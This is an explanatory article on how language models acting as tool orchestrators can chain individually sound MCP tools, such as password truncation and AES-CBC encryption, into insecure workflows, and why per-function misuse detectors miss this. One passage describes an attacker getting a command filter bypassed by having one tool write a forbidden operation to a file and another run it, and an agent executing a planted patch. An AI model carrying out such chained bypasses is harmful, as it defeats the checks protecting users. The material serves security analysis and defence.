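# How language models combine safe-looking tools into insecure workflows

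## What does it mean for a language model to combine functions at runtime?

By itself, a large language model can only take in and produce text, so developers connect it to programs that can open files, query databases or encrypt data. They usually do this through *tools*, which are functions that an application offers to the model, each with a name, a description and a list of parameters. The code that runs when the model calls a tool is its *handler*. An application can offer dozens of tools at once, and the model then acts as *orchestrator*, choosing which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments as it works. Developers can review every handler beforehand, but the model combines the tools only after someone makes a request, so the resulting workflow can be insecure even if each function passed review.

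### From the user's question to the handler and back

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the model emits a structured request, software outside the model carries it out, and the result returns to the conversation. Much of this software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits when they released the current revision on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

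Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The *host* is the application the user interacts with, and it keeps the conversation. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools. A *client* is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows one request through these parts. A user wants to know which three students have the most credits, and a server offers a tool, `sql.query`, that runs database queries.

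1. The host sends the model the user's question together with the names, descriptions and parameters of the available tools.
2. The model answers with a request to call `sql.query`. As the argument it supplies a database query that it has just written: take names and credits, sort by credits, keep three.
3. The client puts this request into the protocol's format, adds an identifier and sends it to the server.
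4. The handler reads the query, runs it against the student database and returns the matching rows.
5. The host adds the rows to the conversation and calls the model again. The model either writes its answer or requests another tool, in which case the loop goes round once more.

The model makes all its choices in step 2 and its later repetitions. Here the argument is an entire database query, which did not exist until the user asked. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the model also determines by default when to use tools and how many to use. A developer can override this by forcing a particular function, restricting the model to a subset of its tools, or switching tool calls off.

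The model makes these choices with little information. As Anthropic points out, the model receives a tool's schema (the formal description of its parameters) and its results, but never its implementation. A well-implemented key-derivation function and a poorly implemented one can therefore look the same to the model, unless the description reveals the difference.

In an ordinary program, a developer writes the calls in advance. If a backup utility derives a key and then encrypts a file, a line in its source code passes the result of one function to the other, and a reviewer can read that line. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara et al., 2026) contrasts the fixed, pre-programmed calls of traditional client-server software with MCP systems, where the model's reasoning loop directs the flow at run time. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan et al., 2026) notes that the exact sequence of calls can vary from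 run to run under similar inputs, so one safe run is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

In a newer mode, OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls several tools, with loops and conditions, and OpenAI runs it in an isolated environment. The sequence of calls then exists as code, but the model writes that code for each request, long after any review of the tools.

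### Weakly coupled tools, and how results pass between them

Tools are *weakly coupled* when their code neither calls the others nor fixes an order of use. Yan and colleagues regard this as typical of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where a server exposes a set of functions and the model works out from the user's words how to combine them. MCP's design principles encourage this, since they include making servers easy to combine and preventing any server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into another server. That isolation protects privacy, but it also means that the author of an encryption tool has no general way to find out where the key came from. The same problem can arise with a single vendor, because two functions in the same server can also be weakly coupled.

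A *tool chain* is a sequence of tool calls in which a later call uses something that an earlier one produced or changed. Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependency between calls. In a *direct dependency*, a value from one tool's output becomes an argument of the next, though the model may alter it first. For example, a search tool returns a web address, and the model passes that address to a download tool. In an *indirect dependency*, one tool stores something in a shared place and another tool uses it. The model might save downloaded content to a file and later call a tool that runs the file. The second call then includes only the file's path, which doesn't show what the file contains or who wrote it.

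Files are one such place, and Wu and colleagues also list database records, search indexes and caches. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds browser state, environment variables and the conversation. The conversation is unusual because a result can stay there for many turns before the model reuses it.

The July 2026 revision of MCP routes more of this traffic through the model. In earlier versions, a server could use a session to store what had happened on a connection. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that sessions were removed and that a server that needs to keep state across calls now issues an explicit identifier, or *handle*, and receives it back as an ordinary argument. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses the example of a shopping basket. One tool creates the basket and returns its identifier, another adds an item to it, and the model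 has to pass the identifier from the first tool to the second. This makes the dependency visible in the record of calls, which helps anyone auditing it. But the protocol handles the identifier as an ordinary string. Passwords and encoded encryption keys are usually sent as strings too, so a check that a parameter is a string accepts any of them.

### Terms from program analysis

*Static analysis* means examining program code without running it. Analysts use it to screen large amounts of code for known weaknesses. For example, Kumar and colleagues ran CodeQL, which lets an analyst query code as if it were a database, and Joern, which turns code into a searchable graph.

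A *call graph* represents each function in a program as a point and each call in the source code as an arrow from the caller to the function it calls. No arrow connects two weakly coupled tools, and Zha and colleagues stress that this holds even when the analyst has the complete source code of both.

A *source* is a place where data enters a program, and a *sink* is a sensitive operation that the data may reach. *Taint analysis* checks whether data reaches a sink unsafely by marking it at the source and tracking the mark through assignments, function calls and return values. Yan and colleagues' sources include user inputs, configuration files and environment variables, and their sinks include calls to cryptographic functions, output operations and file writes. A password that enters as a tool parameter and is used as an encryption key has travelled from a source to a sink, but whether that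 is a flaw depends on what the program did to it on the way.

### Terms from cryptography

An *encryption key* is the secret value that controls a cipher. Anyone who has it can recover the original data, so a key should be long and random. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to try. A *password* is a secret that a person can remember and type. People choose passwords from a much smaller and more predictable range, and attackers try the likely ones first.

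A *key derivation function* (KDF) is an algorithm that turns a password or other secret into an encryption key. KDFs made for passwords, such as PBKDF2, are deliberately slow. They repeat an internal calculation many thousands of times, and an attacker has to do the same for every guess. They also mix in a *salt*, a random value generated for each use. The salt need not be secret, and software normally stores it next to the encrypted data. It gives two people with the same password different keys, so an attacker can't prepare one table of guesses to use against everybody. An attacker can still guess a very weak password, because a KDF only makes each guess slower.

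*AES* is a widely used standard cipher. It encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, with a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Most files are longer than one block, so software needs a rule for handling the rest, known as a *mode*. In *cipher block chaining* (CBC) mode, the software mixes each block of the original with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

Cᵢ = E(K, Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁), with C₀ = IV

Here Pᵢ is the i-th block of the original, Cᵢ is its encrypted form, E(K, ·) is encryption with the key K, and ⊕ is the bitwise "exclusive or". The first block has no predecessor, so an *initialisation vector* (IV) is used instead. The IV may be public, but it has to be new and unpredictable for every message. If a program reuses an IV with the same key, two files with identical first blocks will also have identical first blocks after encryption, so an observer can tell that the files begin the same way.

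CBC hides content but does not by itself detect tampering. If someone flips a bit in one encrypted block, decryption garbles that block and flips the matching bit in the next one, possibly without any error message. *Authenticated encryption*, such as AES in GCM mode, detects tampering by attaching a short tag that depends on the key and on all the encrypted data. The receiving software rejects the data if the tag does not match. Yan and colleagues count encryption without such protection as a misuse separate from any weakness in the key.

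### Insecure composition, with and without an attacker

An *insecure composition* is a chain of tools that each pass their own check but together lack a security property the user needs. Whether a chain is insecure therefore depends on its use. A chain that encrypts data with a throwaway key may be fine for a developer testing a file format, but it is insecure for someone encrypting medical records.

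Some insecure compositions involve no attacker in the conversation. In the example from Yan and colleagues, a user asks for a file to be encrypted with a password, and the model calls an AES-CBC tool with a key that is only a shortened version of that password. The user means no harm, and every handler works as written. The resulting file looks properly encrypted, but someone who later obtains it could try to guess the password. If the server had offered a sound key derivation function, the model could have used it for the same request.

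In other cases an attacker steers the tools. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses those containing forbidden words. An attacker can get around the refusal by having the first tool write the forbidden operation to a file and the second run that file, because the filter checks the command and not the file. They assume the attacker is a remote user without special privileges who can call tools through normal prompts and read public code. The attacker can also be someone other than the user. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, and the model finds one on the web, downloads it, saves it and runs it. If a stranger planted harmful code in that patch, the model runs the stranger's code.

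The two situations need different defences. A filter for malicious instructions would not help with a plain request to encrypt a file, because the request contains no such instructions. The situations also need separate evidence. Zha et al. and Wu et al. both searched for chains that an attacker could exploit, so their results do not directly apply to honest users who receive weak encryption.

### What MCP checks and what it leaves to developers

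The checks in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification cover the form of the exchange. Every message must follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a standard format for requests and replies. Each request carries an identifier that differs from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, and the reply must repeat it so that the two can be matched. Servers list their tools on request, with a schema for each tool's parameters. A malformed request or a call to an unknown tool produces an error.

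Yan and colleagues described much the same baseline in 2025, except that in their account the server declared its tools in a handshake at the start of a session. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake and the session, and each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

These checks cover a single message, or a request and its reply. A call that names a declared tool and supplies a well-formed string passes whether the string is a strong key or half a password.

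The people who build servers and hosts are responsible for the rest. The Model Context Protocol tools page says servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It advises clients to show users the inputs before a call, ask them to confirm sensitive operations and keep logs, and it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. In their overview, the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that the protocol itself cannot enforce its principles of consent, privacy and tool safety. Zha and colleagues list privilege boundaries between tools among the matters left to individual servers, and they describe the protocol's authorisation scheme as optional and unevenly adopted.

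Yan and colleagues add that MCP has no built-in guarantee that messages are genuine or confidential, which in their view pushes developers to write their own cryptographic code. Developers have less need to do this for a remote server behind HTTPS, which already protects messages in transit. A tool that encrypts a user's files uses cryptography for a different purpose, and HTTPS does not make its keys any stronger.

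In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the full conversation stays with the host, so a chain across several servers is visible as a whole only there. The architecture makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and controlling what passes between servers. Whoever builds the host decides what those policies should be.

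## How does a shortened password lead to weak AES-CBC encryption?

In the file-encryption example from Yan and colleagues, the server offers three short Python functions. Two of them turn a password into a key, and the third encrypts data with a key. The strength of the encryption depends on which key function the model calls. Yan and colleagues present this as a simplified example of what could go wrong, and do not report any real case of a model encrypting a user's file this way. The real cases in their paper involve other flaws, such as API keys written into the source code.

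### Two routes to the same encryption function

`derive_key` (called `get_key` in the printed code) converts the password to bytes and returns the first 16, the length of a 128-bit AES key. `secure_derive_key` generates a random 16-byte salt and runs PBKDF2 on the password and salt with 100,000 iterations, which also produces 16 bytes. `encrypt_cbc` encrypts data with a given key using AES in CBC mode. None of the three functions calls another.

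On the weak route, the request goes like this:

1. The user asks the model to encrypt a file and supplies a password, say "purple kettle Tuesday rain".
2. The model calls `derive_key` with the password. The handler returns "purple kettle Tu".
3. This result enters the conversation, and the model copies it into the key argument of `encrypt_cbc`, next to the file's contents.
4. The handler encrypts the data and returns unreadable bytes.
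5. The model tells the user that the file is now encrypted, which is true.

In the better workflow, the model calls `secure_derive_key` in step 2, which returns 16 bytes that look random. The other steps stay the same. `encrypt_cbc` accepts both this key and the shortened password because they have the right length, and the output looks equally scrambled with either one.

A working server would need more code than the printed functions contain. Their calls match those of PyCryptodome, a Python cryptography library. PyCryptodome accepts only AES keys of 16, 24 or 32 bytes, so a password shorter than 16 bytes would cause an error on the weak route. A developer could pad short passwords with zeros to avoid this error, but the resulting key would be no harder to guess than the password. `encrypt_cbc` also does not pad the data, so it fails unless the file's length is a multiple of 16 bytes.

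Two other omissions matter more for recovering the file. PyCryptodome generates a fresh random IV when the caller supplies none, but `encrypt_cbc` returns only the encrypted data and discards the IV. Without the IV, nobody can recover the first 16 bytes of the file. The worked example in PyCryptodome's *Classic modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* avoids this by storing the IV alongside the encrypted data. `secure_derive_key` has a similar fault with worse consequences, since it returns the key and discards the salt. If the user later enters the right password, the function will generate a new salt and a different key, so the user can't decrypt the file unless someone kept the old key.

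If a developer tested both routes by encrypting a file and then starting again from the password to decrypt it, the weak route would come closer to working. Returning the salt and the IV with the results is a simple fix, but testing whether the tools function would not by itself lead a developer to choose the safer route.

### How many keys an attacker has to try

On the weak route, every key is made from a password, so an attacker who obtains the encrypted file can ignore nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. If a user picks *n* characters at random from an alphabet of *a* characters, there are *aⁿ* possible passwords and at most *aⁿ* possible keys. Eight random lowercase letters give 26⁸, or about 209 billion (roughly 2³⁷·⁶). Eight random characters from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard give 95⁸, or about 2⁵²·⁶.

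The right-hand column of this table shows how the work grows if a KDF adds 600,000 iterations to every guess.

| What the user chose at random | Possible keys | Steps to try them all with 600,000 iterations each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 lowercase letters | 2³⁷·⁶ | 2⁵⁶·⁸ |
| 8 printable characters | 2⁵²·⁶ | 2⁷¹·⁸ |
| 16 lowercase letters | 2⁷⁵·² | 2⁹⁴·⁴ |
| 16 printable characters | 2¹⁰⁵·¹ | 2¹²⁴·³ |

On average, an attacker succeeds after trying half the possibilities, which lowers each exponent by one. The last row shows that typed keys can't reach 2¹²⁸ possibilities even in the best case, because printable English characters use only 95 of the 256 values a byte can take.

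People rarely choose characters at random, so the real numbers are lower and can't be worked out from the password's length. "Sunshine1" has nine characters, but an attacker who starts with common passwords will guess it long before trying every shorter random password. In an April 2026 draft of its guidance on generating keys, NIST, the US standards institute, calls making keys from passwords "a questionable practice" and counts such keys as having zero strength unless an approved random generator produced the password.

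That rule applies to both routes in the example. If the user made up the password, NIST would credit the PBKDF2 key with no strength either. The rule is less harsh than it sounds, because it counts only the randomness in the password and not the computation needed for each guess. The two routes differ in how much computation each guess takes.

### Cheap guesses, no salt and a lost ending

On the weak route, a guess at the password is also a guess at the key, so the attacker has no slow calculation to repeat for each candidate. Checking one takes about as much work as decrypting a small piece of the file. Modern processors run AES very fast, which is one reason for its popularity, but that speed helps the attacker when the key is a dictionary word instead of a random value.

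`derive_key` also has no salt, so the same password always gives the same key. If someone encrypts fifty files with one password, an attacker who finds the key for one file can open them all. With a fresh salt for each file, the attacker would have to repeat the slow calculation for every guess on every file.

On the weak route, the key is the beginning of the password in plain text, so anyone who sees the key in a log or a saved conversation also learns most or all of the password. If the user has the same password for an email account, that account is also at risk. PBKDF2 is one-way, so an attacker with a leaked PBKDF2 key can open the file it belongs to but still has to guess the password.

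Truncating the password does the most damage to users who followed good advice and chose a long passphrase. Suppose a user picks six words at random from a list of 7,776, which gives about 2⁷⁷·⁵ possible passphrases. If the words are four letters long with spaces between them, the first 16 bytes hold only three words and the first letter of the fourth, so there are at most about 2⁴³·⁵ possible keys. The user still types all six words and has no sign that the last two have no effect. If the user later changes the password by adding a new ending, the key stays the same.

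The limit is also in bytes, and Python's default encoding uses more than one byte for many characters. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each, so the function keeps only eight of them. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so the cut falls inside the sixth character.

Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a login service must check the entire password a user submits, without truncating it. The rule doesn't cover file encryption, but a file needs the protection at least as much, because a website can lock an account after a few wrong guesses, while nobody can limit the guesses of an attacker who has a copy of the file.

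Even respectable password functions have length limits, but how they handle longer passwords matters. bcrypt, a well-known password-hashing function, takes at most 72 bytes. According to PyCryptodome's *Key Derivation Functions*, the library raises an error for anything longer, which alerts the developer, whereas `derive_key` silently drops the extra characters.

### What PBKDF2 changes, and what it can't

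`secure_derive_key` fixes most of this by using the whole password, a fresh salt and a slow calculation. The calculation's 600,000 iterations, or about 2¹⁹·², add about 19 to the exponent. This measure is rough because it counts steps, and a PBKDF2 iteration and an AES decryption take different amounts of time. Those 19 bits are worth about four more random lowercase letters or three more random printable characters.

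A key derivation function (KDF) with many iterations can greatly increase the computation needed to guess a decent password, but it does little for a bad one. If a password is among the million most common, an attacker needs at most 2²⁰ guesses, and 600,000 iterations per guess raise the total to about 2³⁹ steps. That is only about three times the 2³⁷·⁶ keys possible with eight random lowercase letters and no KDF. A model that chose the better function but accepted "password1" would still produce a file that is easy to decrypt.

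In its 2026 draft, NIST likewise strongly advises people whose passwords protect stored data to choose them by a method that gives a very large amount of randomness. For logins, it requires at least 15 characters when the password is the only protection.

### How current guidance would rate the example

The 100,000 iterations in `secure_derive_key` look dated. They match an older standard from OWASP, a nonprofit whose security guidance many software developers follow, which called for as many iterations as the server could manage and "typically at least 100,000". According to AQtive Guard's *Password based key derivation*, OWASP had raised its figure to 600,000 by May 2023 for PBKDF2 with the hash function SHA-256. *The complete guide to password hashing* (2026) gives the same number for organisations that have to meet US federal cryptographic standards. PyCryptodome recommends at least a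 million, but its default is 1,000, so a developer who uses its PBKDF2 function without changing that setting gets at most a thousandth of the recommended iterations.

*Minimum Password Settings* explains that such numbers are chosen to keep an attacker below 10,000 guesses a second on one high-end graphics processor, which suits this work because it runs many calculations in parallel. The recommended count therefore has to rise as hardware improves.

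Going from the older figure of 100,000 iterations to 600,000 multiplies the attacker's work by six, or about 2²·⁶, which is less than one extra random lowercase letter would add. The paper's better route is somewhat behind current advice, but that matters much less than the difference between 100,000 iterations and none.

A larger criticism is that PBKDF2 itself needs very little memory, so an attacker can run many copies at once on a graphics processor. Newer functions such as scrypt and Argon2id require a lot of memory as well as time for each guess, which makes parallel guessing harder. *The complete guide to password hashing* recommends Argon2id for new code, and *Password hashing* describes it as OWASP's first choice. PyCryptodome's documentation advises developers of new applications to use scrypt or bcrypt instead.

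Most of this advice is about storing login passwords, where a busy server may have to check thousands of them. Encrypting a file happens less often, so the function can be much slower. PyCryptodome lists two sets of values suggested by scrypt's inventor, Colin Percival. The set for logins takes up to a tenth of a second. The set for encrypting files takes up to five seconds and uses 64 times as much memory, about a gigabyte.

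NIST's approved methods for making storage keys from passwords still come from a 2010 document. NIST (2023) announced that it would revise that document to approve an additional, memory-intensive function and clarify how to use PBKDF2. A NIST draft from April 2026 still refers readers to the 2010 version. In the accompanying notice, *Recommendation for Cryptographic Key Generation*, NIST invited comments until 16 June 2026. So PBKDF2 remains a defensible choice where federal rules apply, but developers elsewhere have better options.

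None of these documents treats cutting a password to length as a way of making a key.

### What CBC leaves open even with a strong key

Even with a perfect key, the example would still be flawed because CBC does not detect tampering. PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* points out that the receiver also cannot verify that the data came from the expected sender.

To exploit this, an attacker must be able to change the owner's encrypted file, so stealing a copy isn't enough. The threat is realistic for files kept in a shared folder or with an outside backup provider. On the weak route, files encrypted with the same password also share a key, which lets the attacker move encrypted blocks from one file into another. Tampering usually leaves a garbled block, which the owner might notice in a letter but could easily miss in a large database or a video.

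Tampering can sometimes expose the contents too. A program that decrypts whatever it receives and reacts differently to different kinds of damage can reveal information about the original data. Strenzke and Roth note in *Legacy Encryption Downgrade Attacks against LibrePGP and CMS* that the security problems of unauthenticated CBC in email encryption have long been known. The risk arises if another tool, or the user's own software, later decrypts altered files and reveals whether or how decryption failed. A tool that only encrypts a file on request doesn't create this risk.

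Developers traditionally detected tampering by adding a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that anyone with the key can compute and check. According to PyCryptodome's documentation, combining encryption with a MAC is "not always straightforward, efficient or secure", which is why cryptographers designed authenticated modes such as GCM.

But authentication doesn't make a weak key stronger. An attacker who guesses the key can read the file, change it and compute a valid new tag. A developer has to fix the key and the missing integrity check separately.

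### Are the two functions really harmless on their own?

Yan and colleagues say that both functions appear reasonable individually, though at one point they put "reasonable" in quotation marks. But `encrypt_cbc` breaks rule R7 of their own detector's rules for cryptographic misuse, whatever key it receives. R7 covers encryption without authentication, such as AES without a MAC or GCM. The route through `secure_derive_key` ends in the same function, so it also breaks R7, even though they describe the result as secure. It is secure only in the sense that the key is harder to guess.

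If `encrypt_cbc` is meant as a building block and another tool adds the MAC, the file's integrity depends on whether the model also calls that tool, so security still relies on the model combining tools correctly.

`derive_key` is harder to defend. Despite its name, it takes a password and performs no key derivation. A reviewer with some knowledge of cryptography should reject it without knowing anything about the other tools on the server. The function is not absurd, though, because truncation is good practice on the right input. NIST's draft includes it in an approved method for combining several keys into one, in which the software runs the keys through a cryptographic hash and cuts the output to the length it needs. Any 16 bytes of a good random value are equally unpredictable, but the unpredictability of a password's first 16 bytes depends on what the person typed.

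The example is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a careful review of each function would have found a problem in both. A version without this weakness is easy to build by replacing `encrypt_cbc` with a tool that uses AES-GCM correctly and `derive_key` with HKDF, a standard function for deriving several keys from one strong secret. HKDF is sound for that purpose, and GCM satisfies R7. But according to PyCryptodome, HKDF is unsuitable for passwords, because it is fast by design and does nothing to slow down guessing. If a model passes a user's password to HKDF and the result to AES-GCM, the whole password contributes to the key, and the tool may even add a salt, but each guess still takes little computation. Eight random printable characters still give about 2⁵²·⁶ possible passwords.

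In that version, both tools could pass a strict review. Whoever uses HKDF must ensure that the secret isn't a password, because the code can't enforce this when passwords and random secrets both arrive as strings of bytes.

The faults in the original example come from two functions. `encrypt_cbc` has no integrity check, which would be a fault even with a perfect key. `derive_key` drops characters from the password and uses no salt. But `derive_key` encrypts nothing, so it puts no file at risk until something uses its output as a key, and `encrypt_cbc` hides a file's contents well when the key is random. Someone can open a file by guessing a password only once the model has joined the two functions. If the developer responded to R7 by switching `encrypt_cbc` to GCM and changed nothing else, the encryption tool would pass its review, but the file's password would be just as easy to guess.

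## Why does checking each function alone miss the flaw?

A knowledgeable reviewer should reject `derive_key`, but nobody can read every published tool, so software does much of the checking. Detectors of *cryptographic misuse* look through code for places where a developer has used a sound algorithm unsafely. Such mistakes are more common than broken algorithms. *CrySL* (Krüger, Späth and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study of 269 published cryptographic vulnerabilities, of which 223 came from developers misusing a library and 46 from faults in the library itself.

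### How misuse detectors work

A typical detector first finds the calls to known cryptographic functions. It then traces where each parameter's value came from and checks the results against a list of rules, such as a ban on keys written into the source code.

*CRYPTBARA*, by Cho, Yu and Woo, describes a detector for Python that follows this pattern, starting from a list of 204 cryptographic operations in popular libraries. The paper's example program has three functions. `derive_key` turns a password into a key with PBKDF2, `encrypt_data` encrypts with AES, and `handle_request` calls `derive_key` and passes the result to `encrypt_data`.

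1. The detector finds the AES call inside `encrypt_data`. The key is a parameter, so its value must come from a caller.
2. The caller is `handle_request`, where the key is the result of `derive_key`.
3. Inside `derive_key`, the detector finds a PBKDF2 call with a fixed salt and 1,000 iterations.
4. A language model compares the code and these facts with 11 rules. The rules require an unpredictable salt and at least 100,000 iterations, so the code breaks both.

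*Cryptoscope* (Moffie, Boehm and colleagues, 2025) does the tracing by *backward slicing*. The analysis starts at the call that completes an operation, such as the final encryption, and collects every earlier statement that influences it. Developers often wrap library calls in their own functions and let the caller supply the key or the algorithm. If two modules call the same wrapper with different values, Cryptoscope traces each call separately and can record two different operations.

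It is unclear how much the tracing contributes. The detector built by Cho and colleagues found 94 of the 96 unsafe Python files in a benchmark, while LICMA, an older tool that doesn't follow values between functions, found 10. But the two tools also have different rules. When the researchers withheld the tracing information and kept the rules, their detector still found 89. Most of the files are short snippets, so they contain little to trace.

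Detectors can also fail on a single program. *From base cases to backdoors* (2025), a study of 5,704 calls to cryptographic functions, describes code that appears to select AES in GCM mode but uses ECB, an insecure mode that reveals repeated blocks. Other developers hid unsafe parameters in separately compiled code.

### What a detector would find in each tool

In the file-encryption example, `derive_key` only shortens the password and calls no cryptographic function. Moffie and colleagues state that their tool recognises only calls to standard libraries, not homemade cryptography. Perversely, a function that ran PBKDF2 with only 1,000 iterations would break one of CRYPTBARA's rules, but a function that does no key derivation at all gives the detector nothing to check against them.

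`secure_derive_key` does contain a call to check, and it passes. The salt is random, and the number of iterations exactly meets CRYPTBARA's minimum.

In `encrypt_cbc`, a detector can find the AES call and report that CBC mode lacks integrity protection. It can trace the key only as far as the function's parameter list, because no code on the server passes a key to the function. A detector that ignores keys of unknown origin will miss the weak route, but one that warns about them will give the same warning for the strong route and for almost every other tool that takes a key as a parameter.

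Running the tool instead of reading its code doesn't help much. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) tests tools one at a time with hostile but well-formed arguments and derives its checks from each tool's description, for example that a file path must stay inside a certain folder. But if the description of `encrypt_cbc` asks for a 16-byte key, "purple kettle Tu" is a valid argument. Inspecting the key can't show whether it was generated randomly, because a random generator could have produced the same 16 bytes.

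A handler could still refuse keys made entirely of printable English characters. A random 16-byte key has that form with probability (95/256)¹⁶, or about 1 in 7.7 million, so false alarms would be rare. This check would catch the shortened password in the example, but it would almost never catch a password that had gone through HKDF, because HKDF's output looks random.

### The missing caller

`derive_key` and `encrypt_cbc` don't call each other, so the call graph has no edge between them, but that alone would not stop a detector from connecting them. In the program from Cho and colleagues, the two functions don't call each other either, and the detector connects them through `handle_request`, which calls both and contains the line that passes the key along.

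Without `handle_request`, the code would have the same structure as the file-encryption server, and the trace would end at the parameter list of `encrypt_data`. With an MCP server, the model does the work of `handle_request`, and its decisions are not in the source code.

The server does contain a *dispatcher*, which receives each request, looks up the tool's name and calls the matching handler. A detector could treat the dispatcher as the common caller, but would learn little. When `derive_key` finishes, the dispatcher sends the result to the client, and the key for `encrypt_cbc` arrives later as text in a separate request. A detector tracing the key backwards would find only that it came from an incoming message, as does every argument of every other tool.

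Taint analysis has the same difficulty. It could mark the key as untrusted because it came from outside the server, but it would also mark a good PBKDF2 key, which returns through the client in the same way.

Developers register tools in many ways, including decorators (labels attached to functions in the code) and configuration files. Zha and colleagues warn that a detector whose rules were written for one language or framework may therefore fail to find the handlers at all.

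### Rules that carry a guarantee from one call to the next

A rule can specify what a value needs before a program may use it, instead of listing bad calls. Krüger and colleagues designed CrySL, a language in which cryptography experts describe the correct use of each class in a library. A rule lists the methods a program may call, their order and the permitted values. An ENSURES clause gives a value a guarantee once the program has used the class correctly, and a REQUIRES clause in another class's rule makes such a guarantee a condition for using the value.

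In the paper's main example, the rule for Java's `KeyGenerator` guarantees the property `generatedKey` for the keys that class produces. The rule for `Cipher`, the class that encrypts, requires `generatedKey` for the key it receives. A program gets this guarantee only if it calls the methods of `KeyGenerator` in the right order and chooses a permitted key length, which for AES is 128, 192 or 256 bits. If a class has its own requirements, the program must meet those first, so one guarantee can depend on another.

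Another rule covers `PBEKeySpec`, the Java class that holds a password and the settings for deriving a key from it. The rule forbids the constructor that takes no salt, and its guarantee no longer holds once the program clears the password from memory.

So CrySL can express "this key must come from a proper KDF", which removes the first blind spot. Its rules list what is allowed and give no guarantee to anything else, so the detector doesn't need to recognise truncation as a mistake. If a single Java program cut a password to 16 bytes and used the result as an AES key, the key would lack the guarantee that `Cipher` requires.

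Real programs contain something similar. *Supporting Error Chains in Static Analysis for Precise Evaluation Results* (Wickert, Schlichtig et al., 2024) shows simplified code based on a Java project with 699 stars on GitHub. Its `generateKey` method passes a password's bytes to `DESKeySpec`, which uses only the first eight. `encryptFile` then encrypts a file with the resulting key in CBC mode.

Their detector, an extension of the one built for CrySL, reports seven misuses in this code. It flags the key because of the outdated DES cipher, not because the key was shortened, but these reports show how a failure spreads. The key has no guarantee, so neither the cipher that uses it nor the encrypted output has one. The detector can follow this chain because `encryptFile` calls `generateKey` directly.

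Chains in which one error depends on another are common in ordinary software. Wickert and colleagues found errors in 306 repositories, and 155 of these had such a chain. Most of the chains began with an insecure key.

But CrySL still needs a visible path between the two calls, because its analysis follows the key through the code to check whether the program ensured the required guarantee earlier. On an MCP server, the key leaves the program and returns as text, so even a properly derived key would lose its guarantee.

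The published rules cover Java, but a Python version would have the same problem. It would report an unmet requirement in `encrypt_cbc` whichever tool the model later used to make the key. The warning would indicate that `encrypt_cbc` needs a properly made key, but it would not show that another tool on the same server produces bad keys.

It is also unclear how often warnings about missing guarantees are correct. Krüger and colleagues scanned 10,001 Android apps, of which 4,071 used Java's cryptographic classes, and the scan reported a missing guarantee in 1,079 of these. To measure accuracy, they checked 50 apps by hand, but they left out this type of warning because it is hard to check that way. Their precision figures of 93% and 85% cover only warnings about calls in the wrong order and forbidden values.

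### Sound parts in an unsound order

The password example had a poor component, but the problem is harder when there isn't one. Two components can each meet their own definition of security and still be insecure when combined, because neither definition covers everything the combination needs.

*Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Namprempre, 2000) analyses what happens when someone combines an encryption scheme with a message authentication code (MAC), using both as black boxes. The encryption scheme keeps messages secret, even from an attacker who can get messages of their choice encrypted. The MAC produces tags that an attacker can't forge. In the table, E(M) is the encryption of message M and T(M) is the tag for M. Encryption and tagging use separate keys.

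| Arrangement | Output | Always keeps the message secret? | Always detects changes to the encrypted data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt-and-MAC | E(M) and T(M) | No | No |
| MAC-then-encrypt | E(M together with T(M)) | Yes | No |
| Encrypt-then-MAC | E(M) and T(E(M)) | Yes | Yes |

Encrypt-and-MAC can fail because an unforgeable MAC doesn't have to keep the message secret. Many MACs give the same tag for the same key and message, so an observer can tell when someone has sent the same message twice. A MAC could even include the whole message in its tag and still be unforgeable.

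MAC-then-encrypt hides the tag, but the receiver can miss changes to the encrypted data. Suppose an encryption scheme adds one meaningless bit to its output, and the decryption software ignores that bit. The scheme still keeps messages secret, but an attacker can flip the bit and the receiver will accept the altered data. The message is unharmed in this case, but MAC-then-encrypt doesn't guarantee that the receiver will always reject altered data.

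Encrypt-then-MAC works with any sound cipher and MAC. The tag depends only on the encrypted data and a separate key, so it reveals nothing more about the message, and it no longer matches if someone changes the data. According to Packt's *Security of generic composition*, the proofs assume a *strongly* unforgeable MAC, meaning an attacker can't even produce a second valid tag for a message that already has one.

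Encrypting first and then computing the tag is not always secure. In *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton note that it has become conventional wisdom that only encrypt-then-MAC works in general, but that many caveats have since emerged. One pitfall arises in CBC mode, where the receiver recovers the first plaintext block as P₁ = D(K, C₁) ⊕ IV, where D is decryption. If the tag covers the encrypted blocks but not the IV, an attacker can flip any bit of the first plaintext block by flipping the same bit of the IV, and the tag will still match.

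The same choice could arise between tools. Suppose a server offers one tool that encrypts with a random key and another that computes a MAC, and both are correct. A user asks the model to encrypt a file and protect it against tampering. The model builds encrypt-then-MAC if it passes the encrypted data to the MAC tool, and encrypt-and-MAC if it passes the original file. Only that argument differs, and either way the calls succeed and the tag looks normal. Reviewing each function alone can't reveal the flaw in encrypt-and-MAC, because the flaw comes from which data the model passes to the MAC tool.

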